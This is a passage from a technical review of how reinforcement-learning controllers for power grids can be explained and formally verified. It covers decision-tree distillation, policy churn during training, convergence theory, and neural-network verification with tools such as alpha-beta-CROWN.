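Dobravec and Žabkar use examples to explain a voltage controller's actions. They tested this on Srakovlje, a real low-voltage grid in Slovenia with 26 consumers, seven of whom have solar panels that the controller can adjust in simulation. They recorded the internal activity of a trained neural network over many stretches of 96 quarter-hour steps, sorted the recordings into three clusters, and took the most central member of each as a prototype. Each explanation has the form "this situation resembles prototype X, so take action Y".

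The clusters are not very distinct. On a standard score that runs from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean overlapping clusters, the three-way division reached about 0.1. The prototype model also does not copy the original controller closely. Its mean squared error was 3.218, although the actions run only from −1 to 1, so that the largest possible squared error for one action is 4. If the figure adds up the errors for all seven consumers, the typical error per action is still about 0.7. (The error would be less serious if the researchers measured it before scaling the actions to that range.)

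In a separate comparison over 20 episodes, the version with these prototypes earned 4.7 per cent less reward than the original. The paper also mentions a driving task and does not make clear which task the rewards came from.

A method that summarises typical days is poorly suited to giving guarantees, which matter most on unusual days. Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that their method does not identify outliers and that their offline evaluation ignores the feedback between controller and grid.

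### Exact conversion into a decision tree

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action or a formula. Logemann and Veith convert a network into a tree that gives exactly the same outputs. This is possible because each unit in a network like Cui's is either on or off for a given measurement. Once the on-off pattern is known, the network reduces to a linear formula. The conversion works through the units one by one:

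1. It adds a question to the tree: is this unit on?
2. It checks by linear programming whether any measurement is consistent with the answers so far, and discards the branch if none is.
3. At the end of each remaining branch it writes the linear formula that applies there.

For the two-unit controller, the tree only tests whether the size of the deviation e exceeds 0.03. If it doesn't, the correction is e. If it does, the correction is 5e − 0.12 for a positive deviation and 5e + 0.12 for a negative one. The threshold of 0.12 follows from these formulas.

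The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns that a network's units can form. Twenty units allow about a million patterns, and 512 units allow a number with 155 digits. Discarding impossible branches can greatly reduce this number. For example, 20 units with only one input produce at most 21 straight pieces. The reduction is smaller when there are many inputs.

Logemann and Veith applied the method to a controller that uses the voltages at ten grid nodes to set the active and reactive power of a solar inverter on a simulated medium-voltage grid. The tree had two nodes, and one linear formula covered nearly all the simulated data. For reactive power, the voltage at the inverter's own node had the largest weight, 0.019. They took this as a sign that the network had rediscovered a simple local control rule.

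That reading is fragile, because two other nodes had weights of 0.018 and the ten voltages rose and fell together. The combined effect of the ten weights is easier to interpret. They add up to 0.030, so if every voltage rose by 0.05, the network's raw output for reactive power would change by only 0.0015. Over two simulated days, both power settings stayed within a range of about 1 per cent, so the controller was close to a constant setting, which an operator would want to know.

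People can therefore read this small network's behaviour. But the tree describes only one action at a time, and Logemann and Veith note that explanations and guarantees over longer periods remain difficult. Updating the network would also mean converting it again.

### Replacing the network with a tree

The alternative for larger networks is distillation, in which a simple model learns to imitate the decisions of a complicated one. Logemann and Veith object that a decision tree built from samples covers only what the controller has done so far. Rudin argues that a simpler model used as an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original everywhere would be the original. Even a model that matches the original's predictions almost perfectly may rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending.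 Journalists approximated it with a model that included race, but race correlates with age and criminal history, so the approximation could not show that COMPAS itself used race.

The June 2026 study by Dmitruka and Freivalds shows both sides of this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The task was to prevent overloads by switching lines, generators and loads between busbars, the conductors they connect to inside a substation. The teacher trained for 200,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and skipped quiet periods to concentrate on difficult ones.

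It had not fully converged. At the end of training, its choices were still, on average, about as random as picking among four equally likely actions, and its estimates of future reward explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the actual rewards.

For the students' lessons, the researchers collected states in which at least one line carried more than 85 per cent of its limit. For each state they drew three actions from the teacher's probabilities. They then trained a decision tree with 100 final branches and a forest of 100 larger trees, and ran every controller on 100 episodes that none had seen in training. An episode lasted up to 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks:

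| Controller | Same action as the teacher's first choice | Mean reward | Mean steps survived | Episodes survived in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,822 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Teacher (network) | – | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

Both students outperformed their teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest three reasons: the teacher sometimes drew a poor action at random, while the students always took their top-ranked action; the students' training concentrated on stressed states; and trees are good at using on-off information such as busbar positions. They report no run in which the teacher network always took its top-ranked action, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tree and how much from removing the randomness.

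The tree worked well as a replacement for the network but is much weaker as an explanation of it. It reaches a decision after at most 18 questions, many of them about which busbar an element is connected to, and an operator can follow each one. But the tree and the network disagreed in more than a fifth of the test states. If the disagreements were independent, someone who used the tree to predict the network's next ten actions would get all ten right only 9 per cent of the time. In 99.9 per cent of states, the network's first choice was among the tree's top three, or the reverse, but only one action is carried out. The forest agreed with the network even less often than the tree did and performed just as well as the tree, so agreement was a poor guide to performance.

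The controllers also relied on different inputs. The researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured the effect. The network relied most on line loads, especially the load on one particular line, while both students relied most on busbar positions, especially that of one particular element. An operator who concluded from the tree that the network reacts mainly to busbar positions would be wrong. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree's rules may fail when the same switch positions occur under different electrical conditions.

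Readability did not provide a guarantee either. The tree failed to last three weeks in 41 of the 100 episodes, which the researchers discovered by running it. In one episode that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the tree as a candidate that still needs independent safety checks. Its properties are easier to prove because it is small and fixed, but a fixed tree cannot learn online.

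Rudin goes further and proposes training a readable model from the start. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, so there was little reason to prefer an opaque one. Choosing a readable model may reduce performance more in control than in prediction, since Cui's networks outperformed the best straight-line droop.

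### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour, has concentrated on language and image models. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that researchers have done relatively little of this work on robots. Even for the kinds of network that researchers have studied most, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a gap between what the networks can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

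*From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses control engineering tools to analyse a trained network. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around one operating point, then calculates which internal units respond most to small input changes and which most affect the output. The result holds near that point. Around a deviation of zero, for example, the two-unit controller behaves like a harmless gain of 1, and the analysis would not detect its steeper response to larger deviations.

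Gross and Spieker's co-activation graphs combine this kind of analysis with proof. The model checker first identified the states relevant to a safety property. The researchers then linked units that tended to be active together in those states and ranked the units by their connections. For the taxi's two-job task, the most important inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of finishing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, which confirms that the network depended on them. The model checker provided the guarantee, and the researchers used the graph to explain how the network met it. They tested the method on the taxi and a cleaning robot, and it works only on systems small enough for the model checker.

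### Explanations while training continues

Each of these methods describes a single set of weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic work has mostly described what trained networks have learned, and that how and why the mechanisms form is still largely an open question. The few studies that compare explanations at different stages of training do not involve power grids.

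*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) applies SHAP to a computer-security agent after 10 and 25 training episodes. The attributions were small and spread over many inputs after 10 episodes, but by 25 they had concentrated on whether the agent's probes of other machines had succeeded. The first explanation would have been out of date 15 episodes later, which is consistent with the argument's fourth premise.

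Two studies of language models differ on how fast the internals change during reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) ranks a model's internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can track) by importance. Many features entered or left the top 50 between one saved version and the next. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures average activity over 13 saved versions and finds small, smooth changes, mostly in about ten features. The results may be compatible, because small changes in activity can reorder a ranking when many features are similarly important.

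If the network changed slowly inside, an explanation of it would stay accurate for longer, but a guarantee would not be preserved. On the one-node grid, an update that raises the gain by about 5 per cent, from 3.9 to 4.1, makes the deviation grow by 5 per cent at each step instead of shrinking by 5 per cent.

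## How a deep network's actions change while it learns

The argument's fourth premise, that every update invalidates all findings about the earlier network, is too strong for a droop controller. If training moves the gain from 2.0 to 2.1, the loop remains stable, because both values lie well inside the stable range of 0 to 4. With a deep network, it is harder to tell whether a finding still holds after an update. That depends on how far the actions move, including in situations that played no part in the update, and on how strongly the closed loop reacts.

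### How an update in one situation changes actions in others

A network uses the same weights in every situation. When a training algorithm corrects the output for one measurement, a, it shifts each weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the output at a. The shifted weights also alter the output for any other measurement, b. For small updates the effect is roughly

change at b = step size × error at a × K(a, b)

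Here the error is the correction that the output at a needs, and K(a, b) measures how much the same weights control the outputs at a and b. K is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's influence at a times its influence at b. Researchers call it the neural tangent kernel. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) derives versions of this formula for networks that choose actions and for networks that estimate how good an action is.

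Suppose the step size is 0.1, the error at a is 0.5, K(a, a) = 1 and K(a, b) = 0.8. The update moves the output at a by 0.05, as intended, and the output at b by 0.04. If the output at b was already right, it is now wrong by 0.04.

A lookup table, which stores a separate action for each situation, has K(a, b) = 0 whenever a and b differ. Training on a changes only the entry for a, so a finding about b stays true until b's own entry is updated. But this also means that training on a can't improve the action for b, and a controller that measures ten continuous voltages would almost never encounter exactly the same situation twice. Engineers use networks because their K is not zero, so training on one situation can improve the actions for others.

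A droop controller also couples all situations, but an engineer can write down how. Its action is the gain times the deviation, so K(a, b) = a·b, and a correction to the action at a deviation of 0.02 changes the action at 0.04 by twice as much. This remains true throughout training because K does not depend on the gain.

In a deep network, K depends on the weights, so it changes during training. This happens even in the two-unit controller from the one-node example. Its second unit is active only beyond 0.03, so only the first unit is active at both 0.02 and 0.05. Counting only the two output multipliers, K between these deviations is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0010. If training lowers the threshold to 0.01, the second unit is also active at both deviations, and K rises to 0.0010 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0014. The same correction at 0.05 then disturbs the action at 0.02 by 40 per cent more than before.

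K can stay almost constant in very wide networks that learn in small steps, a case that *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the lazy regime. In ordinary training, K changes more. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) tracked K while networks learned from labelled examples and reports that it changed rapidly over the first three or four passes through the data, then kept changing at a steady rate. An engineer who computed K could therefore estimate the side effects of the next update, but not of one much later in the run.

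### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, were the first to measure how large these side effects are in reinforcement learning. They trained two kinds of agent on 15 Atari video games. Both estimate the value of every available joystick action and take the one with the highest estimate. The researchers counted how often a single update to the network changed the top action in recorded game situations.

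A single update changed the network's preferred action in about 10 per cent of game situations. The average was 9 per cent for one agent, which used only 32 recorded moments of play for each update, and 6 per cent for the other. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the basic algorithm, how many updates a 10 per cent change would take. The median guess was 1,000, and the answers ranged from one to a million.

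The agents' actions kept changing after their performance had levelled off. Each update still changed the top action in about 5 per cent of situations, even in Pong, where play was arguably optimal by then. If these changes were independent, the top action would change at least once in half of all situations within 14 updates. Only one of the two agents changed its actions less in the last quarter of training than in the first.

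To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues took partly trained agents and changed one aspect of the training at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained the agents on fixed data, which the agents' changing behaviour could not affect, and when they replaced the moving targets of reinforcement learning with the total rewards actually received. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They concluded that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a non-linear network, in which any update can affect every situation.

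Near-ties between actions also contribute. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best and second-best estimates reduced churn considerably.

An agent can change its choice of action this often and still play well because many of the changes make no difference. A character that is already falling lands in the same place whatever the joystick does, and going up and then left often leads to the same spot as going left and then up. Churn can even help by making the agent try different actions. Agents on many games learned well without any deliberate randomness, but when the researchers removed both the randomness and most of the churn from the agent's play, performance often collapsed. On a live grid, though, the agent would be trying out actions on customers' supply, so an operator would not want exploration to arise as a side effect of training.

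### Churn in continuous control

Tang and Berseth tested three algorithms that control simulated robots through continuous forces (PPO, TD3 and SAC) and found churn in all of them. They also describe a "chain effect", in which an unintended change in the value estimates changes which actions look best, the altered actions feed into the next round of estimates, and the errors can grow from one update to the next.

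PPO discourages each update from changing the probability of an action by more than a set ratio, but it applies this limit only to the situations in the current batch of data. As Tang and Berseth point out, the same update can exceed the ratio in other situations, including ones that earlier updates had dealt with, without any sign of it in training.

CHAIN, a method for reducing churn, draws a second batch of situations at each update and penalises changes in the network's outputs there. It reduced churn and usually improved learning. With a network four times the usual width, CHAIN raised PPO's average reward on a simulated four-legged robot from 3,014 to 4,917. The penalty makes large unintended changes less common in the sampled situations, but it doesn't limit how large any one change can be.

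Researchers disagree somewhat about how long churn lasts. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026), which uses the rate of change of actions as a training signal, describes the policy as stabilising as training progresses. Schaul and colleagues also found the highest churn early on, so the disagreement is mostly about how much remains at the end. Even a little remaining churn matters for a guarantee if nobody knows where it will occur.

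Training a fresh network does not avoid the problem either. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that separate runs of the same algorithm can earn similar rewards but behave differently. Their method keeps the choice of action more random wherever two value estimates disagree. Across 18 continuous-control tasks, it reduced the difference in behaviour between runs by up to a factor of about 100 without lowering performance. This difference is again an average over the situations that the trained controllers tend to visit.

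### Small changes in a closed loop

Whether a change of 0.04 in an action matters depends on the control loop. On the one-node grid with X = 0.5, any correction between 0 and 0.16 reduces a deviation of 0.04, so a controller that corrects by 0.08 could correct by 0.12 instead and still reduce the deviation. At a deviation of 0.01, the correction must lie between 0 and 0.04. If an update raises it from 0.02 to 0.06, the deviation becomes −0.02, twice its original size.

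The loop also repeats the effect of a change in the controller at every step. This does little harm in a stable loop, where gains of 1.0 and 1.1 both bring the voltage back to nominal and the difference between them fades, but in an unstable loop the difference grows. In a model without physical limits, an initial deviation of 0.04 grows to 0.46 after 50 steps with a gain of 4.1, and to 4.7 with a gain of 4.2, which is only 2.4 per cent higher.

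Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, isolated this effect by removing reinforcement learning. They trained networks to imitate an expert controller for a simulated two-legged walker, using 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each. The simulator and the expert were both deterministic, and the imitator was of the same general type as the expert. The imitation error, which compares the network's actions with the expert's one at a time, fell smoothly, but the reward when the network controlled the walker varied sharply, even between consecutive updates.

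The researchers tried 278 variations. The swings persisted with larger networks, with standard regularisation, and when every update used fresh data. Much smaller update steps and much larger batches helped but slowed training. The best remedy was to run the network with a moving average of its recent weights instead of the latest ones. Block and colleagues attribute the swings to random noise in the updates. This noise is harmless for a single action, but the closed loop amplifies it over hundreds of time steps. An engineer who monitored only the imitation error would not have detected the swings.

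Rahn and colleagues measured how often a single update does serious damage. They took 600 controllers from training runs of PPO, TD3 and SAC, applied 1,000 alternative updates to each, differing only in the batch of data, and ran every result for 1,000 steps. For some controllers, up to roughly 10 per cent of the updates cut the total reward to less than half its most common value. The damaged controllers usually moved like the successful ones until a sudden misstep, after which the robot fell or got stuck. Two controllers with the same average reward could differ greatly in how often updates damaged them, so the reward curve does not show which is close to failure.

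The training algorithm affects how much random change to its weights a controller tolerates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large a random shift in the weights must be before half of the altered copies fail their task. Controllers trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by testing random variations of its weights, tolerated shifts 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO, depending on the definition of failure. Training updates are not random shifts, however, so this is only indirect evidence of robustness during learning.

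Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to make PPO itself less sensitive. Their version predicts the whole range of future rewards instead of the average, and training steers away from situations where extreme outcomes are likely. They trained on four simulated robots with ten random seeds each, and measured the spread (standard deviation) of the total reward after one further update:

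| Simulated robot | Spread with standard PPO | Spread with the penalty on extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |

The spread fell by 75 per cent on Walker2D but rose by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the method helps where PPO's predictions track the effects of updates poorly. The predictions tracked those effects best on HalfCheetah. The alternative of rejecting updates that lead to bad results in simulation reduced the spread on Walker2D only to 643 and also made HalfCheetah worse.

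### When the cost has no slope

In some systems, small differences grow so fast that the total cost may have no slope for gradient descent to follow. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, compare this growth with the rate at which discounting shrinks future costs. In a sensitive system, a small difference between two trajectories grows roughly like e^(λt), where t counts the steps. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that distant costs count less. If λ is greater than −log γ, differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and a plot of the total cost against the network's weights can be a fractal, jagged at every scale. With γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1 per cent per step is enough to meet this condition.

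Wang and colleagues' simplest example has one state variable, which the controller multiplies by a constant at every step until it reaches a limit of 1 or −1. The cost at each step is the variable's distance from zero. Suppose the constant is 2 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The one-node grid at a gain of 6 also doubles its deviation at each step, but with alternating sign. If the system starts exactly at zero, it stays there and the total cost is zero. If it starts one millionth away, it reaches the limit after 20 steps, and the total cost is about 1.4 out of a possible 10. Making the initial error 10,000 times smaller only reduces the total cost to about 0.34, because the cost has no finite slope at zero. Wang and colleagues show that the cost can lose its smoothness in the same way as a function of the weights.

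The condition cannot hold in a loop where differences shrink to zero, because λ is then negative. It also requires an infinite time horizon. Over a finite run with smooth dynamics, the slope always exists, though it can become steep, as in the example with gains of 4.1 and 4.2.

Most algorithms choose actions partly at random during training, which smooths the jagged cost landscape. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the smoothed cost is no longer the cost of the controller the engineer wants to install. Too little randomness leaves the landscape rough, but too much can remove the best controller from it. They say this is why such methods struggle with quadrotor drones, where only a narrow range of controllers works.

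### Where theory keeps every update stable

In linear-quadratic control, the classical linear problem mentioned earlier, the controller multiplies the state by a matrix of gains. The cost, which penalises squared deviations and actions, becomes infinite at the edge of the stable range. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that gradient descent on the gains finds the best controller if it starts from a stable one and takes small enough steps.

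The infinite cost keeps such a run stable, but the proof also has to show that training cannot get stuck. It does this with a property called gradient domination:

cost of K − cost of the best controller ≤ constant × (size of the slope at K)²

K is now the gain matrix. If the slope is zero, the left side must be zero too, so training can stop only at the best controller. With a variant called the Gauss-Newton method, every update provably removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess cost. On the one-node grid with almost no penalty on actions, each update with a step size of 0.5 moves the gain about halfway to 2, from 1 to 1.5 and then to 1.75.

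Fazel and colleagues also show that with three or more state variables, the average of two stabilising gain matrices can fail to stabilise the system. The weight averaging that Block and colleagues recommend therefore does not guarantee stability, even for linear controllers, although it is less risky when the averaged weights are close together.

If nobody knows the system's equations, the algorithm can estimate the slope by simulating the system with slightly altered gains. The convergence guarantee then holds with probability greater than 1 − e^(−d), where d is the number of state variables. This lower bound is 63 per cent for one variable and 99.995 per cent for ten.

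Deep reinforcement learning usually lacks several of the conditions that the proof needs:

- **Infinite cost for instability.** Discounting can make the cost of an unstable controller finite. With γ = 0.9 and squared deviations, the one-node grid has a finite cost up to a gain of about 4.108, although the loop is unstable from 4. If training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, every gain has a finite cost.
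- **A stable start.** Training often begins with random weights, and nothing ensures that they stabilise the system.
- **A safe step size.** Fazel and colleagues calculate theirs from the system's matrices and the initial cost. No such formula is available for a general network on a non-linear system.
- **A usable slope.** Convergence proofs for policy gradients assume that the slope exists, varies continuously and stays bounded in every state. Wang and colleagues show that this can fail. Even where it holds, a deep network need not satisfy gradient domination, so training may stop at a poor controller.

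Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proofs of convergence to the best controller covered restricted classes of system, such as linear systems and those with a finite number of states. They added that the success of these methods on non-linear systems was not well understood. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the theory to systems that are almost linear. A grid may be almost linear near its normal operating point, but it is not when plants are disconnecting.

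### From video games and robots to power grids

The best-known figure, a 10 per cent change per update, comes from video games, and there are good reasons not to apply it directly to a voltage controller. A joystick action switches completely when two nearly equal estimates change places, whereas a voltage controller's output would move only a little. Schaul and colleagues thought that algorithms with a separate network for choosing actions might change much less, although one of their preliminary results suggested high churn there too. Tang and Berseth's experiments show that churn also occurs in continuous control, but not that it is as large, because continuous actions don't switch between separate options and so can't be counted in the same way.

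The comparison with video games is closer for switching lines and busbars. The network that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained chose among 219 switching actions, and a small change in its outputs could replace one action with another. Some replacements would be as harmless as moving the joystick during a fall, but others could overload a line.

The robot studies have the opposite weakness. They use continuous actions, but a walking robot is always close to falling, so small errors matter more than they would in a well-damped grid. A voltage loop with a gain of 1 halves every deviation, and the effect of a slightly wrong action soon fades. The robots are a better model of a grid under stress, because a plant that disconnects at a fixed voltage can lose its whole output over a tiny difference in voltage, much as a robot with a slightly different gait can misstep and fall.

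None of these studies tested a grid controller, and their results are mostly averages over sampled situations. To conclude that a controller found stable before an update is still stable after it, an engineer would need a limit on how much the update can change the controller's action in any permitted condition. An average doesn't provide that limit, because an average change of 0.001 over a thousand situations could mean a change of 1 in one situation and none in the others.

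## Proving properties of a fixed network, and what an update does to the proof

Verification can provide a limit on a fixed network's outputs that holds in every permitted condition, without anyone having to interpret the weights. The software treats the network as a long list of additions, multiplications and ReLUs (the usual name for units like those in Cui's networks) and works out which outputs it can produce for a range of inputs.

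Neural networks can fail on inputs very close to ones they handle well, which is another reason not to rely on trials alone (Evans and Armellin, 2026, *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*).

### Bounding the output over a range of inputs

Take the one-node grid with X = 0.5 and ΔT = 1, and a controller made of two ReLU units with a slope of 3:

u = 3·max(e, 0) − 3·max(−e, 0)

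new e = e − 0.5·u

The property to prove is that a deviation within ±0.05 is still within ±0.05 one step later.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges of values through the network. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.05, so u lies between −0.15 and 0.15, and the new deviation lies between −0.125 and 0.125. These bounds are correct but don't prove that the deviation stays within the limit. The method doesn't track how u depends on e, so it includes the combination of a deviation of 0.05 and an action of −0.15, which never occurs.

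Linear bound propagation keeps the link by enclosing each unit's output between two straight lines in e. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a ReLU whose input can have either sign. The upper line joins the unit's outputs at the two ends of the range, which here gives 0.5e + 0.025 for the first unit. The lower line passes through zero with any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/6, the bounds combine like this:

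1. The first unit outputs at least e/6, and the second at most −0.5e + 0.025.
2. So u is at least 3·(e/6 + 0.5e − 0.025) = 2e − 0.075.
3. So the new deviation is at most e − 0.5·(2e − 0.075) = 0.0375.

By symmetry it is also at least −0.0375, and the limit holds. Other values of α are valid but may give looser bounds, so the software searches for a good one.

Case splitting on the sign of e removes the remaining slack. If e is positive, the first unit is on and the second off, so u is exactly 3e and the new deviation is −0.5e, which lies between −0.025 and 0. By symmetry, if e is negative, the new deviation lies between 0 and 0.025.

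| Method | Bound on the next deviation | Limit of ±0.05 proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | ±0.125 | no |
| Linear bounds, α = 1/2 | ±0.0625 | no |
| Linear bounds, α = 1/6 | ±0.0375 | yes |
| Split at zero, then linear bounds | ±0.025 (exact) | yes |

Now suppose an update raises the slope to 5. The new deviation is −1.5e, which reaches ±0.075, so the limit no longer holds. The old proof is still correct for the network with a slope of 3, but it does not apply to the one now running.

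Li and colleagues describe a tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, that applies these steps to large networks. It first searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds none, it tries linear bounds on the whole range. If those are too loose, it splits the range into boxes and bounds tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

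### From one action to a closed loop

On the one-node grid, the one-step proof also covers every later step. Each deviation in the band leads to another in the band, so the voltage stays there unless there is a new disturbance. Most systems need a proof that covers many steps of the loop, because they can move away from their target before coming back, as a pendulum or a generator can.

One way is to compute reachable sets, by feeding each range of possible states back in as the next starting range. With exact bounds, the deviation starts at ±0.05 and halves at every step, so it is below 0.002 after five steps. With plain intervals, the range grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step and is nearly ±5 after five. Evans and Armellin reduce this kind of error by enclosing spacecraft trajectories with polynomials instead of straight lines. With a polynomial of order n, halving the size of a box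 divides the error bound by 2ⁿ⁺¹, so splitting boxes quickly tightens the bound. They apply the method to a rendezvous in orbit and a transfer from Earth to Mars.

A reachable set covers only as many steps as someone computes. A Lyapunov function covers all future time. It is an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state), for some κ > 0

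For the controller with a slope of 3, V = e² works because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. The verifier has to check only one step from every state in the region. For the earlier controller, whose slope rises from 1 to 5 beyond a deviation of 0.03, e² shrinks as long as the deviation is below 0.12. A verifier could prove this for deviations within ±0.11. For ±0.13, it would return a counterexample such as 0.125, which leads to −0.1275. An engineer could find the controller's safe range by trying different limits, without working out the threshold from the weights.

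For larger systems, somebody has to find V. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems* (Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is generally no method for writing down a formula for V when the system is nonlinear, even if engineers know the system's equations. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to serve as V since the 1990s. The learned V can be wrong during training without doing harm, because the verifier checks it afterwards. If the check fails, the loop may still be stable and V simply unsuitable.

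Verifiers check boxes of states, but the region that V certifies, {V < ρ}, is usually rounded. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier to prove that, for every state in a surrounding box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box.

Training can make verification easier. The common method is to search for states where V fails to shrink and add them to the training data. Certified training adds the verifier's bounds to the training loss, and Li and colleagues report that a simulated drone's controller trained this way was five times faster to verify. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) defines V so that it is positive away from the target for any weights, which leaves fewer conditions to verify.

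### Why exact answers can take so long

Deciding whether any input in a given box makes a ReLU network's output break a linear limit is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm given the input that causes it, and that a fast method for every such question would also yield fast methods for many other hard problems.

A standard puzzle in that family is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", holds. A network can encode this puzzle by representing each variable as an input x between 0 and 1, and its negation as 1 − x. For each clause, the network adds up the three values and caps the sum at 1, which takes one ReLU. The output is the total of these capped sums minus a penalty of min(x, 1 − x) for each input, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. With 200 clauses, the output can reach 200 if and only if the puzzle has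 a solution, so proving that the output always stays below 200 means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

No fast method is known for solving all NP-complete problems, but it hasn't been proved that they require exponential time. Whether a fast method exists is the open P versus NP question. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so particular networks can still be easy to verify. Looser answers also take less computation. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding a network's exact extremes is NP-hard, but bounding its linear relaxation takes only a closed-form calculation.

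Closed loops have a second source of cost, the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives a worst-case limit on the number of boxes its method examines. It grows like

(√n · K / δ)ⁿ

for n state variables on a box with sides of length 1, where K is the steepest slope of the quantity under test and δ the required accuracy. With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 20,000 boxes for two variables, 1.6 billion for four and 216 trillion for six. The method uses the curvature of the network to discard large boxes early, so it should usually need far fewer.

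### What researchers have proved about power-system networks

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, present what they believe to be the first such guarantees for power systems. Their networks classify operating points as safe or unsafe if a line should fail, and do not control anything. An operating point is the output of generators and wind farms and, in some cases, the load. The researchers represented each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem that a commercial solver can solve exactly.

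On a grid with 162 nodes, the network had 17 inputs and four layers of 100 units. The solver proved that the network outputs "unsafe" whenever every generator and wind farm runs below 65.2 per cent of its range. The true figure is 66.2 per cent, so the network slightly underestimated this limit. The proof took 22 to 30 seconds for a version in which training had set 80 per cent of the weights to zero. For the full version, which was almost equally accurate, the solver had produced no result after 50 minutes. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has reason to plan for it during training.

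The same calculations found faults that ordinary tests had missed. On a 14-node grid, a network classified 99.8 per cent of test cases correctly, yet changing the inputs of one safe case by 0.5 per cent made the network classify it as unsafe. On a 9-node grid, adding 1,152 such examples to the training data raised accuracy on new cases from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent.

Later work moved from judging operating points to choosing them. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) uses alpha-beta-CROWN to account for uncertain loads and renewable output when a neural network estimates whether the grid would stay stable after a fault. Giraud and colleagues worked with grids of up to 793 nodes. Their neural networks take the demand at every load and predict the voltages for the cheapest permitted way to run the grid, which operators otherwise find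 by slow optimisation.

The researchers trained one network in the usual way and another with an extra cost on its worst possible violation, bounded by linear propagation. Afterwards they used alpha-beta-CROWN to find the smallest violation they could rule out, for any demand between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal at each load. They limited each search to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 on the larger ones. The table gives the voltage violations per unit of nominal voltage:

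| Nodes | Usual training: worst in 5,000 tests | Usual training: proved ceiling | With worst-case cost: worst in tests | With worst-case cost: proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the ceiling. A ceiling of 53 times the nominal voltage reflects loose bounds more than the network's behaviour. The extra training penalty cut the ceiling to 0.35 but increased training time from 20 hours to 28. Because 0.35 is still seven times the permitted deviation of 0.05, the proof limits the size of a violation without ruling one out. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling may be too high for widespread use. They did rule out overloaded lines on the 57-node grid.

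These networks are much larger than any in the closed-loop results, but each proof covers a single calculation. Their outputs do not affect their later inputs, so the question of stability does not arise.

### How large a closed loop can be

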